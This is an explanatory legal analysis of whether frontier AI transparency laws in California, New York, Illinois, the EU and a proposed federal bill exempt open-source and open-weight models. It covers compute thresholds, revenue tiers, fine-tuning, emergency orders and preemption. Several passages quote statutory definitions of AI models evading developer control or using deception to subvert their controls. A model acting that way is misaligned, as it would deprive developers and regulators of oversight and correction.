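# Open-Source and Operating-System Exemptions in Frontier AI Transparency Laws

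## What do frontier AI transparency laws require?

Frontier AI transparency laws require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans, describe each model when they release it, and report serious incidents to a public authority. Some also require an outside audit. California enacted the first American law of this kind in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. The European Union's much broader AI Act includes comparable rules, and a bill in Congress would replace the state laws with a single national one.

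The American laws largely require the leading laboratories to do what they were already doing voluntarily, which is to publish safety frameworks. California's legislature acknowledged this voluntary reporting in the findings that open its act, SB 53, but considered it too inconsistent to protect the public. The legislature focused on the most advanced systems because it wanted early warning about them "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (archived in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

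### Models, weights and licences

A large AI model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network text, images or other data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of words, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the company that made it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour, usually at a small fraction of the original cost.

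Legislators chose to measure a model's power by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train it, because a developer can know that number before anyone has tested the model. For a language model, engineers usually estimate the total as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 for its heaviest duties and below the American threshold of 10^26. Reaching 10^26 would take 10,000 chips about 116 days if each performed 10^15 operations a second, and longer in practice if that is their top speed, because real chips run well below it.

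The American laws count the compute from both a model's original training run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward) that the developer later applies. A base run of 9 × 10^25 operations followed by another 2 × 10^25 therefore makes a frontier model. Under SB 53, a developer becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the compute threshold.

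Open source is an older idea from ordinary software. Programmers write software as source code, and an open-source licence lets anyone use, study, copy, modify and redistribute that code. Anyone who dislikes a project's direction can therefore maintain a separate version, called a fork, without asking permission. Linux is an example of open-source software that others build on. Strictly speaking, it is only a kernel, the core program that allocates a computer's memory and processor time. Groups such as Debian's volunteers combine it with thousands of other open-source components into a complete operating system, called a Linux distribution, and others build their own distributions from Debian's.

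AI models fit this scheme badly. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the licence may withhold some of the freedoms. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for instance, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Even under a fully permissive licence, the developer may keep the training data and training code private, so outsiders can run and alter the model but can't study how it was made. Nobody can read a file of weights the way a programmer reads source code. Many open-weight models don't meet the definition of open-source AI published in 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The AI definition calls for the code and detailed information about the data as well as the weights.

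### Five laws side by side

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the entire original article with a text that follows California's, often word for word.

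Illinois was the third to enact such a law, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A bipartisan group introduced the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House on 23 July (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

| Law | Legal status | Who is covered | Effective date | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
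|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | Safety framework, transparency report, summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Enacted, effective 2027 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 1 January 2027 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
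| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted, effective 2027 | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million (engrossed bill) |
| EU AI Act, chapter V | In force | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties for systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; for systemic-risk models also testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
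| Federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Bill, introduced 23 July 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with two higher tiers set by revenue and AI spending | None yet; framework and first audit due a year after enactment | Framework, transparency report, incident reports, yearly audit; for the top tier, continuing assessment by a licensed verifier | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for breach of an emergency order |

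Lawyers disagree about how uniform the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and treats them as a national standard in practice, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The first view is clearly right about definitions, because the three laws describe a frontier model in nearly identical words. The laws differ in deadlines, penalties and audits, but a company that operates nationwide can deal with most of these differences by meeting the strictest version. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would settle the matter by barring states from enforcing their own duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which make up most of the three state laws.

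Under the state measures, a developer above the compute threshold but below $500 million in revenue must publish a basic report and report incidents. However, the penalty clauses in California and New York name only large frontier developers. The same is true of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as engrossed, a version earlier than the one the governor signed. Under the federal bill, any frontier developer could face the daily fine.

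### The evidence a developer has to produce

Most of the documents that the American laws require concern catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of several listed things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Risk from information that is already public in similar form does not count. New York adopted the same definition, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same 50-person and $1 billion figures. A biased hiring tool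 or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice would fall outside these definitions. The EU's term, systemic risk, is broader and includes effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including the capability levels at which they would consider a model dangerous, the tests for those levels, the safeguards that follow, the protection of unreleased weights against theft, and the people responsible for carrying out these measures. To write the framework truthfully, a developer needs a working testing programme and an internal chain of command. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. Each developer chooses its own capability thresholds. California penalises developers for failing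 to publish a framework, making misleading statements about it, or failing to follow it, so a developer that makes few commitments has few it can violate. New York requires slightly more, asking developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The federal bill would go further and have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. The basic report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Someone who worked on the model could complete this report within an hour. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results,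 the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their framework. California lets them include all this information in a model card or system card, the technical description that laboratories already publish with their models.

Those summaries depend on the catastrophic-risk assessment, the most expensive piece of evidence to produce. A developer cannot summarise results without testing for weapons assistance, autonomous hacking and loss of control, and judging whether its safeguards work. The duty also covers unreleased models. Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from their own internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York, the summaries go to an office within the Department of Financial Services, and that office must agree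 to any alternative schedule. The EU Act directly requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with standardised protocols, including adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave, and to document the results.

Incident reports work to a clock. In the state laws a critical safety incident is one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
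- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe one has. The engrossed Illinois bill and the federal bill also allow 72 hours. When there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all four texts require the developer to warn an authority that can act, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of hours.

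California's reporting mechanism asks only for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Detecting an incident is harder, and calls for access logs on the weights, monitoring of the model's behaviour, and a way for users to report harm. The federal bill would make detection harder still because it drops the condition of death or injury, so any unauthorised access to the weights and any loss of control would count.

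Illinois is the first state to add a yearly outside audit. Under the engrossed bill, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and take no notes. The auditor's report covers deviations from the law's requirements, the developer's internal controls, the audit method and any conflicts of interest. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. The audit requires internal records such as test logs, release decisions and the names of those who approved them. Because it measures compliance, a developer could pass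 with a modest framework that it follows faithfully.

The federal bill contains a similar audit and adds a stricter check for the largest companies. At least every six months, a licensed verifier would report on whether the safeguards themselves are adequate, which the bill defines as keeping a model's expected benefits above its catastrophic risk. California and New York require no audit, only that a developer's framework describe how it uses third parties. The EU chapter does not require a yearly audit, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself when the documents it receives are insufficient.

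### Exemption and threshold

Many developers have none of these duties, either because a law explicitly exempts them or because they fall below its thresholds. An explicit exemption is a clause that names a group or a product and frees it from a duty. Section 1426 of New York's act, for example, exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, and Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium. An explicit exemption for open source would likewise have to name open-source software, models or distributors, as some clauses of the EU Act do. Exclusion by threshold needs no such clause. A start-up whose largest training run used 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties as a frontier developer because it is below the compute threshold in the definition.

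The start-up and the university may both have no obligations now, but their positions would differ if each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The university would still have no obligations under New York's law if the work was academic research. The start-up would become a frontier developer and have to publish a transparency report and report incidents. Once its revenue, including that of its affiliates, passed $500 million in a calendar year, it would have to meet the full set of requirements the following year. The university's exemption covers academic research, so a commercial product from the same laboratory could fall outside it.

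The thresholds can also change even if the developer does not. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. The federal bill would let the Commerce Department raise its compute and money thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. California's legislature, by contrast, left open the possibility of covering more developers. Its findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

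## Do the American frontier laws exempt open-source models?

The American frontier laws generally treat an open-weight model like any other. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has no exemption for open-source or open-weight models, universities or non-profit organisations, and its text does not contain the terms "open source" or "open weight". California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider the views of the open-source community, among other groups, when it recommends changes to the act's definitions, but this requirement does not exempt anyone from the act's duties. New York's exemption for academic research would help a university that publishes weights as part of its research, but not a company or charity that publishes the same weights. Illinois's engrossed bill appears to follow the same approach, since it also sets coverage by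 compute and revenue.

The FRONTIER Act, which regulates models, doesn't mention open-source software, but the larger draft it came from does. The act's sponsors, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, released that draft, called the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from Trahan's office, lists support for maintainers of critical open-source software and a report on open-source security in its table of contents. The sponsors wanted to protect such software, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft therefore treated open-source code as infrastructure that needs money and security work. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills and put the frontier safety rules into the FRONTIER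 Act.

Most open projects still owe nothing under these laws, because they fall outside the definitions.

### Why most open models fall outside

The laws apply only to foundation models. The FRONTIER Act defines these as AI models trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks, and the state laws use much the same definition. An open model that only predicts protein structures or transcribes speech wouldn't meet it, however much compute its developers used. The laws also don't cover software libraries for training models or programs for running them, because these aren't models. The duties apply to whoever trained the model, so a hosting platform that only stores someone else's weights isn't a frontier developer.

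Compute excludes most of the general-purpose models that remain. Many recent open-weight models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the network. The weights that a token does use are the active parameters, and for such models they take the place of total weights in the usual estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a hypothetical open-weight model with 49 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 8.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the American threshold. The statutes count the computing power actually used, so the calculation should use active parameters rather than total parameters. If the model had a trillion parameters in total, using that number would give 1.8 × 10^26 operations and lead to the wrong conclusion that the law covers the model.

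The formula covers only the main training run, but the laws also count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and then learns from the ones that score well. If generating a token takes two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes six, this model would have to generate and learn from about 230 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, nearly eight times the amount of text in its original training data. That is a very large amount, but a developer could cross the threshold this way without a bigger main run.

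The best-documented large open-weight models were trained with well under 10^26 operations. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from December 2024 with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 by the same formula. Compute for the largest releases of 2026 is harder to estimate. Developers often publish parameter and token counts but seldom say how much compute they used for reinforcement learning, so outsiders may have only a rough estimate of the total that counts under the law.

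A run of 10^26 operations is also getting cheaper. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. New York's original bill covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million. The final law dropped the cost test to match California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Falling prices will therefore bring more developers under the law, including some that give their models away, whereas the cost test would gradually have excluded some models above 10^26 operations.

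### Revenue and spending

The states reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act's "large" tier instead requires more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, both measured over the preceding 36 months. The "very large" tier raises these thresholds to $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively.

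A developer must meet every federal condition to enter the large tier, so a project without revenue would never enter it, even if it spent $5 billion on training. A profitable company that trains one frontier model cheaply could also stay out. The table applies the tests to five invented developers, all of which publish their weights.

| Hypothetical open-weight developer | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
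|---|---|---|
| Volunteer group; model at 8.8 × 10^24 operations | No duties | No duties |
| Non-profit; model at 2 × 10^26; no revenue; $1.2 billion spent over three years | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| Start-up; model at 2 × 10^26; $30 million in revenue a year; $1.2 billion spent over three years | Basic duties | Large tier |
| Software company; model at 2 × 10^26; $600 million in revenue a year; $400 million spent over three years | Large tier | Basic duties |
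| Technology conglomerate; model at 2 × 10^26; $50 billion in revenue a year; $40 billion spent over three years | Large tier | Very large tier |

The non-profit's position depends on what counts as gross revenues, which the federal bill doesn't define. A charity that received $60 million in grants over three years would meet the first condition if grants count. The bill counts spending that a developer has "paid or incurred", so a project that trains for free on a sponsor's machines might record almost no expenditure.

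Both tests count affiliates' money, which matters because several of the best-known open-weight models come from divisions or subsidiaries of very large companies. Meta, for example, could not escape the upper tiers by placing an open model in a unit that earns nothing. But the federal definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a subsidiary that its parent owns directly could argue that the parent's revenue doesn't count. This looks like a drafting error that Congress could fix with a few words.

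### What an open-weight developer above the thresholds would owe

Publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deploying it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and California's definition is almost the same. Someone who downloads a set of weights can usually do all four, so the developer would have to publish its transparency report before or when it uploads them. The risk assessment has to be right before the release, because the developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, as it could withdraw a model offered only through its own servers.

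The definition excludes access given mainly to let a third party develop or evaluate the model. A laboratory could therefore send unreleased weights to an outside testing group without publishing a report. An open project that shares unfinished versions with its contributors could try to rely on the same exception, but its case would be weaker if it posted them publicly, because anyone could then download them for any purpose.

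A second clause affects companies that open a closed model later. The federal bill requires a new transparency report when a developer makes a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how it deploys the model that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill lists "releasing a model weight" as one of three examples. A company that sold access to a model and later published its weights unchanged could therefore have to issue a second report. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to set criteria for such changes.

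The report's contents depend on the developer's size, though only indirectly in the federal bill. The bill requires every frontier developer to report the results of catastrophic-risk assessments, but only those made under its safety framework, and only developers in the two upper tiers have to write a framework. A smaller developer without one could apparently leave those items blank and publish little more than basic facts about the model. For an open-weight model, the entry on restrictions would mostly describe the licence.

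A large developer's framework must also cover the security of its weights. The federal bill limits this requirement to "nonpublic" weights, and California's act limits it to unreleased ones, so neither treats publication as a security failure. The developer would have to protect the model until release, and keep protecting any versions it did not release, such as one trained without safeguards.

Incident reporting fits open weights less well. The federal bill makes unauthorised access to weights, or unauthorised modification of them, reportable even when nobody is hurt, so the licence matters. Almost no download or modification would be unauthorised under a permissive licence. A more restrictive licence could lead to more reporting, because modifying the model in breach of limits on certain uses or companies might be a reportable incident. The bill also makes "loss of control" reportable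 without defining it. A developer that publishes weights deliberately gives up most of its control, but Congress presumably didn't mean to count every open release as an incident.

Open-weight developers often argue that their model adds little danger because similar models are already available. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk affects this argument. It excludes risk from information that people can find in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could point to a textbook or a scientific paper, but not to a rival's open model. However, another clause counts help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and a rival's open model is publicly available. Because the two clauses seem to conflict, a developer would be unwise to skip an assessment on the grounds that someone else had already released a similar model.

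Open-weight developers also have less choice about where the law applies. New York's act reaches models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A company that runs its own model can block customers in New York, but once it publishes the weights, it can't stop someone in Brooklyn from running a copy. The model may then be operating in the state. The federal bill is similarly broad, covering models available or used in interstate or foreign commerce. On its face, it would apply to a foreign laboratory whose weights Americans can download, although a fine might be hard to collect.

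California dropped the requirement that would have been hardest to reconcile with open release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have full shutdown capabilities before they began training, and that SB 53 has no such rule. A developer can switch off its own servers but not copies of an open model on other people's computers. Legislators had tried to address this problem in SB 1047 by limiting the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control.

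### Does fine-tuning make someone a frontier developer?

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 170 trillion tokens, using about 2 × 10^26 operations, and publishes the weights. A graduate student then fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of legal documents. This takes about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, or 1/170,000 of the original run, and renting the chips would cost around $1,700 on the assumptions used above. The resulting model incorporates all of the company's original training, but the student has also trained it, though only briefly.

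The FRONTIER Act gives some support to the view that the student is now a frontier developer. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both "the original training run" and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The definition does not require the same developer to have done both. Training the student's model took more than 10^26 operations in total, so it is a frontier model. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained" a frontier model, and fine-tuning is a form of training.

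The better reading is probably that the student is not covered. The definition of a frontier developer also requires the entity to have trained its model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold. Every frontier model meets the threshold by definition, so these words add nothing unless they refer to the entity's own computing, and courts generally avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. The reference to a preceding model also has an obvious purpose, which is to stop a company from splitting one large project into two runs and claiming that neither meets the threshold.

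California's wording makes the student's case stronger. SB 53 counts the computing power the person "has used, or intends to use" to train the model, and the student has used almost none. The federal definition keeps most of California's wording but omits this phrase, perhaps only to shorten the sentence. The omission makes the definition less clear, and the stakes would be higher because any frontier developer that breaks the federal reporting rules could be fined up to $1 million a day.

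Under the final text of SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the result only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The European Union also uses a numerical threshold for modified models, set as a share of compute. The enacted American laws have no equivalent. The FRONTIER Act's planned criteria for substantial modifications may not settle who counts as having trained a modified model, because the bill defines a substantial modification as a change in how a developer deploys a model.

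Reading the law in the student's favour could also exempt a well-funded company. The company could take an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, add 9 × 10^25 of its own, and make the model much more capable at cyberattacks. If only its own computing counts, the company is below the threshold and has no frontier duties for the new model. The original developer wouldn't have to report on that version either, since it didn't make or release it. The broader reading would cover this company, but also thousands of hobbyists. A fine-tuning threshold set between the student's computing and the company's would cover the company without covering the hobbyists.

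### Emergency orders and copies already released

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power has no revenue test, so it would apply to a non-profit above the compute threshold as well as to a large company. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

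Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the bill explicitly extends a suspension order to any version made by changing the model's weights, whether by fine-tuning, merging it with another model, pruning (removing some weights) or quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). The order also covers later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. This goes well beyond the definition of a frontier model, which depends only on training compute. A small model trained on a suspended frontier model's answers could fall under the order even if it was trained with a millionth of the threshold compute.

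The order binds a narrower group of people, which includes the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. A hosting platform that kept distributing the weights for the developer after receiving notice might well fit this description. Someone who downloaded the model months earlier and runs it independently probably would not. The order could technically apply to that person's altered copy without binding that person.

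For open weights, such an order would therefore be effective mainly before release. The Secretary could stop an upload or have the developer take down its official copy, but couldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. The bill's reporting system doesn't give the government much time to act before release. A developer may publish its transparency report when it releases the weights, and only the very largest developers would have a licensed verifier examining their work before then.

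### Preemption and the bill's future

The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would shield even open projects that it doesn't otherwise regulate from some state laws. Section 9 bars states from imposing duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting on any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum size. A small open-weight laboratory whose model used 10^25 operations would have no duties under the federal law, and no state could add any on those three subjects. Although preemption wasn't drafted as an exemption, it would therefore do much of what an explicit one would do for small projects.

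The protection would last even if smaller models became more dangerous, because the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. Trahan's office, in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), nonetheless describes this power as a way to reach developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If better training methods let an open project build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it. California's legislature expected that it might one day need to regulate developers behind the frontier, but Section 9 would stop it from doing so in these areas.

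States would keep their general consumer protection, criminal and privacy laws, as well as rules that protect children, including age verification. The June draft would have put a three-year block on state laws about how developers build models. Rep. Lori Trahan's office told Saxena that this would affect a California law requiring summaries of training data and parts of the state's content-labelling law. By July the preemption clause covered only the catastrophic-risk subjects in the federal bill, according to Trahan's office. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the draft, now supports the bill.

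A further change, which Trahan outlined on 19 November 2026, would reverse much of the effect on small projects. It would turn the clause into "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal act would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days after the outline that she had not released the full text. A state law with a lower compute threshold would seem to count as more protective. If so, a state could cover open-weight models that the federal act does not, and a developer that publishes weights everywhere at once would in practice have to meet the strictest state's rules.

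The bill has made little progress in its original form. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action as of September. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in that month's elections, and Trahan is now reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it and could rewrite its definitions.

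### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a rival proposal in Congress called the AEGIS Act. It would require testing, safety plans, public reports on new models and outside evaluation, and it would override some state laws. Neither Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) nor *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, mentions a special rule for open weights.

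The draft builds on a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. If it keeps the framework's financial test, it would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act for well-funded open-weight laboratories without customers. Baker Botts describes the framework as covering developers of very large models that exceed either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research. A non-profit that spent $1.2 billion on open models in one year would be covered even if it had no revenue. The FRONTIER Act would keep it in the lowest tier as long as it had no revenue.

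Anthropic's leaked bill would give the government less power to stop a release than the FRONTIER Act would. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and could do so only for an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue an order without going to court. The extra step matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, since people can copy the weights while the judge considers the request. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" on X but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Safety advocates objected more strongly that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and on 20 October Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic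 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would revise it.

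## How far does the European Union's open-source exemption reach?

Unlike the American frontier laws, the EU AI Act explicitly exempts open-source projects from some of its duties. It has separate exemptions for AI systems and for general-purpose models. A system is an application, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the trained network inside it. A developer who publishes both may qualify for one exemption but not the other.

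### Open-source AI systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems from the entire Act if their developers release them under free and open-source licences, with three exceptions. The Act still applies if someone markets the system or puts it into service for a high-risk use, such as policing or running critical infrastructure. It also applies if the system does something that Article 5 prohibits, such as social scoring, or if it falls under Article 50, which requires developers to ensure users know they are talking to a chatbot and to mark AI-generated content.

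Because of these exceptions, the exemption has little effect. Osborne (2025) points out in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that it covers only systems with minimal or no risk, such as spam filters, which carry no obligations anyway. A start-up that releases an open-source chatbot must make sure it tells people they are talking to a machine, just as the maker of a closed one must.

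Ordinary open-source software may benefit more from Article 25(4). Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system must normally give its maker written documentation, but the article exempts those that release their tools or components under an open licence. The exemption does not cover suppliers of general-purpose models.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows no change to the wording of Article 2(12), but the amendments did change when the exceptions take effect. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until those rules start,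 a program for ranking job applicants has no high-risk duties, whether it is open-source or closed. From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems, including open-source ones, that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material.

### Open-source general-purpose models

The exemption for models matters more because it removes duties that developers would otherwise have. Those duties apply only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission raised this threshold from its first proposal after deciding that the smallest models in its examples, which came from universities and research non-profits, did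 not represent the models the Act should cover. This test is indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition even if its training took 10^24 operations. The developer must also supply the model "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free, so a hobbyist's upload may not count.

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) set out the exemption. It applies to developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, information about its architecture, and information about how to use it. These developers don't have to:

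- write technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, which the EU's AI Office and national authorities could otherwise request;
- write documentation for companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems;
- appoint an authorised representative in the EU, if they are based elsewhere.

A developer that qualifies for the exemption must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting copyright holders who have opted out of text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. Legislators kept these duties because, according to Recital 104, publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data or about how the developer respected copyright. The summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", according to Recital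 107 as reproduced in the European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*.

The July 2026 amendments seem to have left this arrangement unchanged. An October news report from Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), still describes open models without systemic risk as exempt from some documentation requirements, but not from the copyright policy and training summary.

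Under Recital 102, a model counts as highly transparent once its developer has published the weights, architecture and usage information. These disclosures describe the model well enough but are less useful as evidence of its safety. The exemption removes the requirement for technical documentation, which would include evaluation results, and a developer need not publish those results to qualify. An authority that wanted to know whether an open model gives dangerous help with weapons might therefore have to test it, which the published weights make possible.

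### Licence, publication and payment

To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must let people freely access, use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission lists several terms that disqualify a licence: restricting use to non-commercial or research purposes, banning redistribution, requiring an additional licence above a certain number of users, and requiring separate commercial licences for particular uses. Meta's Llama licence would not qualify because of its threshold for monthly users. Developers may require users to give credit and to distribute modified versions under the same terms.

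The Commission is less clear about safety restrictions. In one paragraph of its guidelines, it says that a licence should allow use with no restrictions beyond attribution and sharing on the same terms. In a later paragraph, it lets developers restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups. A licence that forbids weapons development might therefore meet the Commission's criteria but not the Open Source Initiative's definition, which doesn't allow limits on fields of use. The guidelines give no examples of acceptable safety terms, so developers with a long list of forbidden uses can't be sure they qualify for the exemption.

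Information about usage must cover at least the model's types of input and output, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into an AI system. Training data and training code are not on the list. A model can therefore count as open source under the AI Act without meeting the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition of open-source AI.

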